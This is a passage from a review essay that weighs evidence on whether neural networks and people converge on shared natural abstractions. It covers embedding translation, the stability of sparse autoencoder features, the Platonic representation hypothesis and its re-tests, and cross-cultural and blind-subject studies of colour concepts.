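The translator maps both models' embeddings into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. Translating a text's embedding to the other model's space and back should give nearly the original embedding, and translation should preserve the distances between texts. The translator can use only the overall shapes of the two sets of embeddings, so it can succeed only if those shapes are alike.

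Jha and colleagues tested the translation method on new passages, in batches of 8,192. They counted how often a translated embedding was closest to the target model's embedding of the same passage. Among their five main models, the 14 translations between models built on different underlying networks were correct 82% to 100% of the time, compared with about zero without translation. The other six translations are uninformative because they were between models built on the same network, BERT, and untranslated embeddings already matched correctly at least 99% of the time.

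These results also show a weakness in cosine similarity, a popular measure of how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction. When translating embeddings from the model GTR to E5, vec2vec averaged 0.83 and found the right passage 84% of the time. A standard matching algorithm, which had the advantage of working with embeddings of the same texts, also averaged 0.83 but found practically none of the right passages. E5's embeddings presumably all point in roughly the same direction, so a wrong answer scores nearly as well as a right one.

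This is this section's best evidence so far for a usable translation, but it covers only a narrow class of systems. All the models are text encoders trained to place similar texts together, and Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective and the same type of data. Translation into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, was right between 0% and 35% of the time. Qwen, by far the largest model, appears in only one pairing, where the translator succeeded about 90% of the time with 1,024 candidates. Between unrelated models, translators trained on encyclopaedia passages still worked on most tweets (53–100%), but they were right only 1–60% of the time on medical records. By Wentworth's standard, then, the translation is faithful on familiar material but much less robust outside it.

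Failures of the method are hard to interpret. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators for one pair of unrelated models, changing only the random starting weights. Only three reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success, a researcher who tries five times has about a 33% chance of failing every time, even though a good translation exists. On another pair, cutting one model's training set from a million embeddings to 10,000 reduced accuracy from 92% to 1%.

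### Matching individual features

None of the methods so far picks out single concepts. For that, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity h from a long list of ingredients:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F.

Here b is a constant, each eᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activity, and zᵢ measures how much of that direction is present. Training forces nearly all the z's to be zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

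Researchers can compare two autoencoders trained on one network by the angles between their features' directions. Directions in different networks are not comparable, so researchers match those features by which inputs activate them. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this matching by learning one list of features for both networks at once and giving each feature a direction in each network. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one network, the feature belongs only to the other network. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so its features need the same checks as those of other sparse autoencoders.

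The most basic check is to run the tool twice on one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired their features to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the direction it uses to read the layer's activity and the direction it uses to rebuild that activity each had a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less) with the matching direction of the same partner. Only 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

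A researcher who used these autoencoders to compare two identical copies of Pythia could wrongly conclude that the copies had mostly different concepts. The overlap increased with more training and decreased with longer lists of features. Paulo and Belrose also found that many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a second run might not find a feature even if it looks sensible.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results, some of which put the overlap above 90%, to shorter lists and an older type of autoencoder. They also found more overlap when they used that type, so the choice of tool evidently has a large effect on the measured overlap.

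Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features an autoencoder finds could be a network's basic units, which would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They then added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, one at a time. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction of the network's activity, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information.

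Longer lists have a different defect because they can include combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it takes only one, and the autoencoder is trained to use few at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts chose the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

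The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may not break down neatly. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and did not include the very largest autoencoders. Even so, one person could find "blue" and "square" in a network while another found "blue square", and this mismatch would not show a difference between networks. This is a serious problem for claim 1b, because the length of the list of features partly determines what the separate features are.

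### Same content, different axes

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but they used a different network, more features per autoencoder and a stricter matching rule.

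The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity each time, so the features were not random. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field using grids with different axes.

This does not establish that the network's concepts in that region shade into one another, since an autoencoder may be unable to pull separate concepts apart. In the same paper, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the data contained 20 separate features there.

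### Reading a low score

A low score can have several causes, and different follow-up tests point to each:

| Cause of the low score | What further tests would show |
|---|---|
| The networks have different abstractions | The score stays low under several methods that do recognise known matches, and each network demonstrably uses the features that the other lacks |
| They encode the same abstraction differently | A simple trained translation works in both directions, and works much better than one from an untrained network |
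| The instrument is poor | The score is also low for two runs on one network, or for artificial data with known shared features |

An encrypted copy, like the one discussed earlier, would look like a different abstraction to all of these methods.

Untrained networks or shuffled inputs provide a baseline that a similarity score should exceed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the connecting layer learns by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues ran their autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions of some features in the random network, so a convincing description alone is not evidence that a network has learned a concept.

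Training an autoencoder twice on the same network gives the highest score a researcher can expect. In an invented example, autoencoders find 30% of features shared between two different networks, 42% between two runs on one network, and 2% when one network is untrained. The 30% is then (30 − 2)/(42 − 2), or 70% of the way from the untrained baseline to the repeated run, although on its own it looks like a failure to converge. Training the same design again from new starting weights is a separate control that measures how much networks differ by chance. Researchers need to know this before they attribute a difference to design or data.

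Finally, a concept can be readable from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers remove it and see what changes. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of stable features and, separately, groups of unstable features that were four times as large, because unstable features activate less often. Removing the unstable features made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next word, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. If two networks differ only in their unstable features, the difference is weak evidence against convergence. Removing a single feature is a less reliable test, because a network that stores the same information in several places may perform just as well after losing one of them.

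## Whether neural networks converge when their design, data or goals differ

Researchers have compared networks that differ in starting weights, design, training data, type of input and training objective. Agreement between two copies of one design is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Harwood's rival view, that similar systems form similar abstractions, also predicts it. Agreement between systems with very little in common would be much stronger evidence.

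### Different starting weights

Yixuan Li and colleagues (2016), in an early study of what they called convergent learning, trained several image classifiers with the same design from different random starting weights and matched neurons across the networks. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, and others did not. The unmatched features do not refute claim 1a, that systems draw on one small pool of abstractions, because two networks could learn different features from that pool. A defender would still have to explain why networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, learned different features.

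Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the operations of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Each rearrangement can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. Mathematicians already know all the basic ways of doing this, called irreducible representations. This group has seven, and any of the five larger ones is enough to solve the task.

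According to their analysis, the networks did use such representations, but different networks used different ones and learned them in different orders. This counts against the idea that every network ends up with the same abstractions. It still fits claims 1a and 1b well, because all the representations came from one short, discrete list. Wentworth's capability condition does not exempt weak systems from the claim that abstractions are discrete, so the experiment could have counted against his view. But the mathematics of groups guarantees that this list is discrete, and nothing comparable guarantees it for abstractions such as trees or cars.

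### Different designs and training data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are becoming more alike. It predicts that as networks grow and learn to do more tasks, they will converge on a single statistical model of reality, whatever their design or kind of training data.

Their case rests partly on earlier work. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two image networks, one trained mostly on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places, and the combination still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and other simple patterns, so the networks were most alike in the features that least resemble a concept such as "tree". Another team joined a text encoder trained on one language to a decoder trained on another, without training a connecting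 layer, and the pair still worked.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training data and objectives. They grouped the networks by how well they did on a standard set of vision tasks, then measured how far the networks in each group agreed about which photographs were similar. Networks in the better-performing groups agreed more with each other. Wentworth's view predicts this, since he expects differences between systems to matter less as the systems become more capable. If the best networks had been no more alike than the worst, that would have been evidence against his view.

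The best networks may also be alike because developers copy successful designs, some of which succeed partly because they run well on the available hardware. Huh and colleagues list the hardware and researchers' preference for human-like systems among the limits of their argument. A fairer comparison would hold design and data fixed and vary only ability, which is hard to do with networks that other people have trained.

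More recent measurements confirm that networks agree closely when they take the same kind of input. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) ranked all pairs of inputs by how far apart each network placed them, then correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.95 for vision networks from one family and about 0.82 for networks from two different families. Six language models that read captions of the same pictures agreed at 0.94 to 0.98, even about the fine differences between pictures of one type of object. Hallgren had said he would count it against the hypothesis if AI systems represented reality in unrelated ways, which these systems clearly do not.

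### Pictures and text

Comparing a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text is a harder test of convergence. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision networks, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random neighbours would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

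They also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. In the ideal case, the similarity it gives to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If rain and umbrellas each appear in a tenth of all scenes, and appear together in a twentieth, the fraction is 0.05/0.01 = 5. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The sentences then occur together exactly as often as the pictures, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities.

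Real captions don't match pictures one to one. Suppose cars, buses and petrol pumps each appear in a tenth of scenes, no scene has both a car and a bus, and pumps appear with cars in a twentieth of scenes but never with buses. For cars and pumps, the fraction is again 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5. If captions call both cars and buses "vehicles", the fraction falls to 0.05/(0.2 × 0.1) = 2.5, and the text no longer distinguishes cars from buses. Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits how far two networks can agree, and they found higher scores with more detailed captions.

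The derivation concerns only how similar things are to one another. Two systems can agree perfectly about those similarities and still divide the world along different axes, as the earlier example of logarithms of speed and temperature showed, so the derivation is not evidence for or against discreteness.

Huh and colleagues propose that three pressures make networks converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They expect convergence only among systems trained to do many things well, so a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might share very little. This restriction is close to Wentworth's capability condition and has the same weakness unless someone specifies how many tasks are enough.

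### What the re-tests found

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared networks of very different sizes, but CKA similarity scores rise with network size even when the activations are pure noise. With 1,024 inputs and a vision network of 1,024 neurons, noise alone would give a score of about 0.50 for a language model of the same width and 0.67 for one with 8,192 neurons. A plot of CKA against model size would then appear to show convergence between networks with nothing in common.

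*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this in 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original set-up. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks.

| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

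Better language models still matched vision networks more closely on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. Little evidence remained that the overall arrangements were converging. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* also points out that the original hypothesis requires one of the strictest kinds of agreement, while the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, is one of the loosest.

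Koepke and colleagues also questioned the comparison of nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in a vision network may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and about the single nearest from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement stayed about the same when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours.

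Some of this drop would happen even if both networks tracked the same thing. Two slightly inaccurate thermometers may agree about which of ten cities is closest in temperature to London, but they will not agree about which of ten million rooms is closest. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections, so errors peculiar to each network can't explain the whole drop. The language models may still all be missing whatever the captions leave out.

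To test this, the researchers wrote longer captions for a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement improved, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision networks. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In their own figures, though, the disagreement does not seem to be confined to details. Within categories, agreement between pictures and text was 77–85% of what vision networks reached among themselves. Between categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 reached by the two vision networks that agreed least.

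One study tested 55 language models, including recent ones. In 2024, language models that were more capable had agreed more with vision networks. The newer models no longer followed this trend when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and their agreement with vision networks seemed to level off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are informative enough. Both studies find that a vision network and a language model agree much less than two networks of the same kind.

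These results count more against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's. Two minds can both have the concept of a car without agreeing on which two cars in a car park are most alike, so agreement about broad categories is roughly what claim 1a requires. But neighbour scores can't establish that the networks have a separate concept of a car. Koepke and colleagues would also expect the networks to show the remaining agreement just because they learned from overlapping internet data.

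### Different training, similar performance

Networks can also perform equally well while working differently inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour of every point. People had bred some of these networks over many generations by repeatedly choosing which pictures to vary next. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to produce the same pictures, and the outputs were nearly identical. In a bred network, changing one connection could open and close the skull's mouth, but changes to its trained copy tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a "fractured entangled representation", because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places and mixes unrelated ones.

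This is a failure to converge, but Wentworth would not count it as a refutation. Each network draws a single picture, an even narrower skill than Harwood's pixel game, and the trained network never had to draw a skull with its mouth open. The result matters more as a warning about the research method. If larger networks are often fractured in the same way, a network's good performance is little reason to expect it to contain the tidy, separate abstractions that claim 1b describes.

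*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two nearly identical networks trained on the same task with different objectives. The task was to find a reward in a maze with six left-or-right choices. One network learned with DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the other with PPO, which mainly adjusts the choice of action directly. Both solved the maze.

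DQN tended to represent mirror-image positions similarly, while PPO tended to represent positions similarly when they called for the same move. For example, on a two-by-two board with the reward in the top right corner, the two squares next to the reward are mirror images. Both are one step away from it, but an agent has to move up from one and right from the other.

In the full maze, only 5% of the pairs of positions that required the same move were also mirror images, so one grouping could not be a side effect of the other. A third method, which gathers experience like PPO but estimates rewards like DQN, produced the same grouping as DQN, so the training objective is the most likely cause of the difference.

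Harwood could use this as a cleaner version of his example about selection pressures, since the senses, surroundings, task and nearly all of the design are the same. Wentworth can answer that an agent trained in one maze is not a general-purpose system. He can also cite the same paper's finding that, on selected Atari games, methods that picked up the symmetries of the environment transferred better to new tasks than methods that grouped situations by action. If that holds widely, agents that have to do many things would be under pressure to group situations by symmetry.

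Halvagal and colleagues measured which positions each network represented similarly, but this does not show what information could be translated between the networks. PPO's network might still contain the information DQN uses, in a form that a simple program could extract. But its estimates of future reward were less accurate than DQN's, so some of that information was probably missing or hard to use.

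### Different goals

Wentworth's own test calls for highly capable systems with different goals in mostly the same environment. Wijmans, Straub and colleagues ran roughly this experiment with much simpler agents in *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020). The agents moved through realistic 3D copies of rooms and had to find an object such as a fridge. The researchers randomly split the objects into two separate sets, trained different agents on each set, and compared the parts of the agents' networks that process visual input.

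Agents with different targets differed no more than agents with the same targets and different random starting weights. The researchers found similar results in four more environments and with a second network design. This is weak evidence by itself, because they used a variant of canonical correlation analysis, and Kornblith and colleagues had found such measures poor at recognising even corresponding layers. More support comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers froze the visual part of a network trained on one set of objects and trained a new agent on top of it to find the other set. The new agent learned faster than one trained from scratch, so the first agent's vision was useful for goals it had not been trained on.

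But these goals hardly differ. Someone looking for a fridge and someone looking for a sofa both have to recognise walls, doors and furniture, and both want a short route. In Harwood's terms, the experiment changes which pixel has to be black but leaves the scoring rule much the same.

*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a wider range of tasks, reusing representations from one set of training tasks on 173 others, ordered by similarity to the originals. Some representations helped on similar tasks but did worse than learning from scratch on dissimilar ones. This suggests that narrow training can discard what a different goal requires. The result fits Harwood's view, but it is also consistent with claim 1a, since narrow agents may keep different parts of the same pool.

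Vision networks offer some indirect evidence. Some learn to name the object in a picture, while others learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts. Huh and colleagues cite work in which the two kinds aligned closely. But CLIP, which had learned from both pictures and captions, aligned less closely with language models after further training on the narrower task of classifying pictures.

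None of these experiments satisfies Wentworth's conditions. The navigation agents and maze solvers are not general-purpose systems, and the more capable vision and language models do not have widely different goals. The experiments have not produced the result that he says would falsify the hypothesis, but they had almost no chance of producing it.

### The world or people's descriptions of it

Even if networks agreed perfectly, we still wouldn't know what their shared representations refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a network responds to dogs and occasionally to foxes, it might represent dogs and make mistakes, or correctly represent "dog or fox". Similarly, a network that responds to dogs might be tracking a kind of animal or what people photograph and call a dog. The two nearly always occur together in its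 training data, and no similarity score can separate them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. It argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

Two networks trained on the same human-made data could agree because there are only a few good ways to summarise the world, or because people had already summarised it for them by taking the photographs, writing the captions and deciding what was worth recording. If someone gives the natural abstraction hypothesis a probability of 0.7, and thinks such data would make the networks agree nine times in ten whether or not the hypothesis is true, then seeing them agree should leave that probability at 0.7.

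Some of the evidence has less of this problem. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's networks learned from a mathematical operation, not from descriptions of it, and still drew on one short list. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in small photographs, and got roughly the arrangement that language models learn from text. People chose what to photograph, but not how often one shade lies next to another. Neither case involves anything like everyday objects, where people's own categories could matter most.

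One critic trained in theoretical physics developed the shared-data argument at length in 2026. She argues that networks do converge, but on the human-scale world as people record it. Cameras register roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people then decide which pictures to keep. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would widen the range, but they also come from instruments that people designed according to their own theories. A network trained only on quantum simulations or on data about the large-scale structure of the universe might learn concepts that don't match ours.

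She also disputes the physics behind the hypothesis. To calculate a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells, and the motion of the molecules doesn't determine how they should do this. She thinks theories that work at different scales often don't fit together smoothly, so physics looks more like a patchwork than a single description from which the rest follows. If so, even a system that learned from data at every scale might not form one unified picture.

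The best reply is that Wentworth does not need a unified picture. The world still abstracts well if each scale has its own compact description, and claim 1a lets different systems use different descriptions. The Platonic hypothesis is more vulnerable to this objection because it predicts a single end point. As claim 1c would predict, people have also learned quantum mechanics and cosmology despite having senses suited to neither.

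The argument about cells is weaker than it looks, because making every cell smaller adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of a gas with a fixed number of molecules. Smaller cells do not change which quantities collisions conserve, so energy, volume and the number of molecules remain the useful summary. A more radical regrouping could favour other quantities, but only for an observer with very different instruments, and Wentworth had already conceded that point to Soto.

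The reply does not remove the problem of shared data. The critic accepts that convergence on human-made data is useful for alignment, and objects only to treating it as a guarantee. If she is right, researchers can expect to find human concepts in AI systems as long as companies train them on human photographs and text. They would also have reason to be less confident about systems that learn mainly from data the systems gather themselves. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that the concepts will survive this change if the systems are capable enough and still have to deal with the same world.

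## Whether machines share the concepts of people

People have similar brains, bodies and senses, so they are more likely than other minds to share abstractions. Agreement among people is therefore only weak evidence about minds in general, as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in *Natural abstractions*. They think psychology might be more useful for finding evidence against particular abstractions being natural. If two societies categorize the same things differently, there is little reason to expect every capable machine to use either society's categories.

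### Colours and living things across languages

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can show the same samples to speakers of any language. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages in 1969. Between 1976 and 1980 they and William Merrifield ran the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages of small, non-industrial societies. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the design. Interviewers showed 330 coloured chips in a fixed random order to an average of 24 speakers of each language and asked them to name each colour. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white. The speakers also pointed out the best example of each colour term.

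Languages have different numbers of basic colour terms. English has one for blue, while Italian has two, *azzurro* and *blu*. But according to *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, Berlin and Kay found that the borders between terms run through roughly the same areas in different languages. They also proposed that languages add new terms in a sequence of seven stages. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* recounts that researchers argued about these claims for two decades, until Kay and Regier analysed the survey statistically and found support for universal patterns.

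This is weaker support for natural abstractions than it looks. Hue varies continuously, so unless the colours of the things around us cluster, there are no gaps between colours where everyone would put a border. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* looks for the explanation in the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to different wavelengths. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* describes another possible cause. Laboratory participants learned an invented set of two to six colour terms from examples and then applied them to new colours. As the terms passed from learner to learner, they came to resemble those of real languages. On both accounts, people agree on colour terms because of how they see or learn, as Harwood would expect, and a machine with a different camera might put the borders elsewhere.

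The disagreements are also hard to interpret. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) studied the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. Hadza speakers left many of the sample colours unnamed and agreed little on names for most of the others. Yet the familiar categories appeared in rough form when the researchers analysed individuals' use of terms across the whole community. Some languages use one word for both blue and green, although their speakers can see the difference. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* cites evidence from a comparison of speakers of English and Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, that having two words makes the two colours seem further apart.

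A missing border between colors is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because under claim 1a people can use coarser or finer versions of the same abstractions. A language with a border through the middle of what English speakers call green would be stronger evidence against claim 1b, because neither language's color categories would be a finer version of the other's.

The concept of a tree is the standard example in this debate, so it would be useful to know whether every culture has it. Cecil Brown compiled the "life-form" terms of many languages, which are words for very broad classes of plants and animals, such as trees or birds. Languages differ in how many they have. Brown listed three for Iwaidja, an Australian language, but thought they might be labels for classes that were still forming. Critics quoted in *Symmetry in category systems across languages* object that the notion of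 a life-form does not apply across languages, and that his lists leave out many other broad categories of economic, ecological or intellectual importance. If they are right, what people do with plants affects which broad groups of plants they name. Claim 1c could still be true, because it requires only that speakers without a word for trees could learn the concept quickly.

### Colour without sight

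People blind from birth are the human counterpart of Harwood's black-and-white camera. Blind adults easily meet Wentworth's capability condition, so their knowledge of colour is a fair test of the hypothesis.

Many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can reason about what causes things to have their colours, according to *Consensus Paper*. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that people with this condition associate colours with emotions much as everyone else does.

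But blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people sorted animals by colour, size, height, shape and texture. Both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, by Connolly and colleagues, all but a few blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but the blind participants did not use colour when asked to sort the fruits and vegetables into groups.

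Brain scans suggest that sighted and blind people may store similar knowledge differently. In one experiment, they judged how similar colour words were. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that the similarities showed up in a colour-sensitive part of the visual cortex in sighted people, and in regions related to language in blind people. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex when people thought about birds or about words like "flash" and "sparkle". One explanation is that everyone has an abstract record of visual concepts, and that sighted people have an additional sensory record for colours. Nobody knows why colours would differ from other visual concepts in this way.

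These studies support Wentworth over Harwood on one point, that a mind without the relevant sense can still acquire the concept. But blind people have human brains and learn about colour from sighted people, in a language full of colour words. The studies therefore support claim 1c, that a general system can learn the concept, but don't show that a colour-blind machine would arrive at it by itself. The sorting task also illustrates Brill's distinction between being able to learn an abstraction and using it. Most of the blind participants knew that bananas are yellow, or something equivalent, but had no reason to group things by colour.

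### Picking the odd one out

Psychologists often compare people's concepts with a machine's by showing three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a car, most people choose the car. The largest collection of such answers, part of the THINGS database, contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

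There are about 1.06 billion possible trios of 1,854 objects, so even this collection covers less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill in the rest with a model. It gives each object i a list of scores xᵢ, one for each of several dimensions, and measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores dimension by dimension and adding up the results. The predicted chance that people will find i and j the most similar pair, and so reject k, is

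exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)].

If the cat and dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to the car, the model predicts that 79% of people will pick the car as the odd one out.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* summarises a study in which Du and colleagues applied this approach to judgements by people, the language model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. In each case 66 dimensions were enough. Many of the machines' dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", were easy to interpret. The machines' dimensions also corresponded closely to the human ones and to activity in brain regions that specialise in faces and places.

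This is good evidence for claim 1d, at least for everyday objects, but poor evidence for claim 1b, because the method, like a sparse autoencoder, produces separate dimensions whatever the underlying concepts are like. Both machines had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so the problem of shared data remains.

The agreement is also incomplete. People agree with one another on only about two-thirds of these trios, and random choices would be right a third of the time. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a language model's internal representations to predict people's choices. The predictions fell short of 67.67% accuracy, the most that people's agreement with one another would allow. The comparison was hard because the people had seen pictures and the model had worked from text.

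### Words for feelings and sensations

Yudkowsky expects machines to match human concepts of physical things better than human concepts that depend on the mind that holds them. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) comes closest to testing this. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on emotion, salience and mental imagery, but less close on the senses and bodily movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its improvement was associated with its additional training on images.

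The result seems to count against Yudkowsky's expectation, because the models did well on emotion and worse on how things feel to the touch. But people often write about emotions, so a model can learn from text which words are happy or frightening. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what a system would represent for its own purposes, and a system can answer questions about feelings accurately without organising its own thinking around them. The two models are also old, and the newer one's gains suggest that further training on pictures, sound and movement could close much of the sensory gap.

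A machine that misjudges people's feelings may have the right concept but too little information to apply it. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) describes a similar problem in people. The study tested how well blind and sighted people recognise what others intend, feel and believe in conversation. The groups gave different answers despite having a similar ability to reason about other minds. Sak-Wernicka attributes the difference to information that blind people miss, presumably including facial expressions. To tell whether a machine lacks the concept or only the information, researchers would have to give the machine and the people the same evidence.

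### Agreement at one level and not another

The average score on odd-one-out questions can hide where people and machines disagree. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 473 people to three types of question. Coarse questions compared objects from very different categories, fine questions asked for subtle distinctions within a category, and boundary questions tested whether people and networks draw category boundaries in the same places. They scored each network by how often it gave the majority's answer, then repeated the test after training the networks to imitate human judgements.

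| Type of question | Networks before the extra training | Networks after it | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, the best networks matched people on category boundaries, so they had counterparts to people's concepts of everyday objects. Networks did much worse on the coarse questions. The lowest score, 36.1%, came from an image classifier and was barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. This classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. It could recognise a lizard, but the way it arranged its categories showed little sign of a broader category of animals.

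(Networks could score higher than people because each network was compared with the majority, and the majority is more predictable than any one person.)

Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected this in two steps. They first took a network called SigLIP and adjusted its representation x of each picture with a linear formula,

x′ = Wx + b,

choosing W and b so that the new similarities would predict the human answers in THINGS. The adjusted network agreed with people 61.7% of the time, where the limit was about 66.7%. It then judged a very large number of new trios of photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce its judgements.

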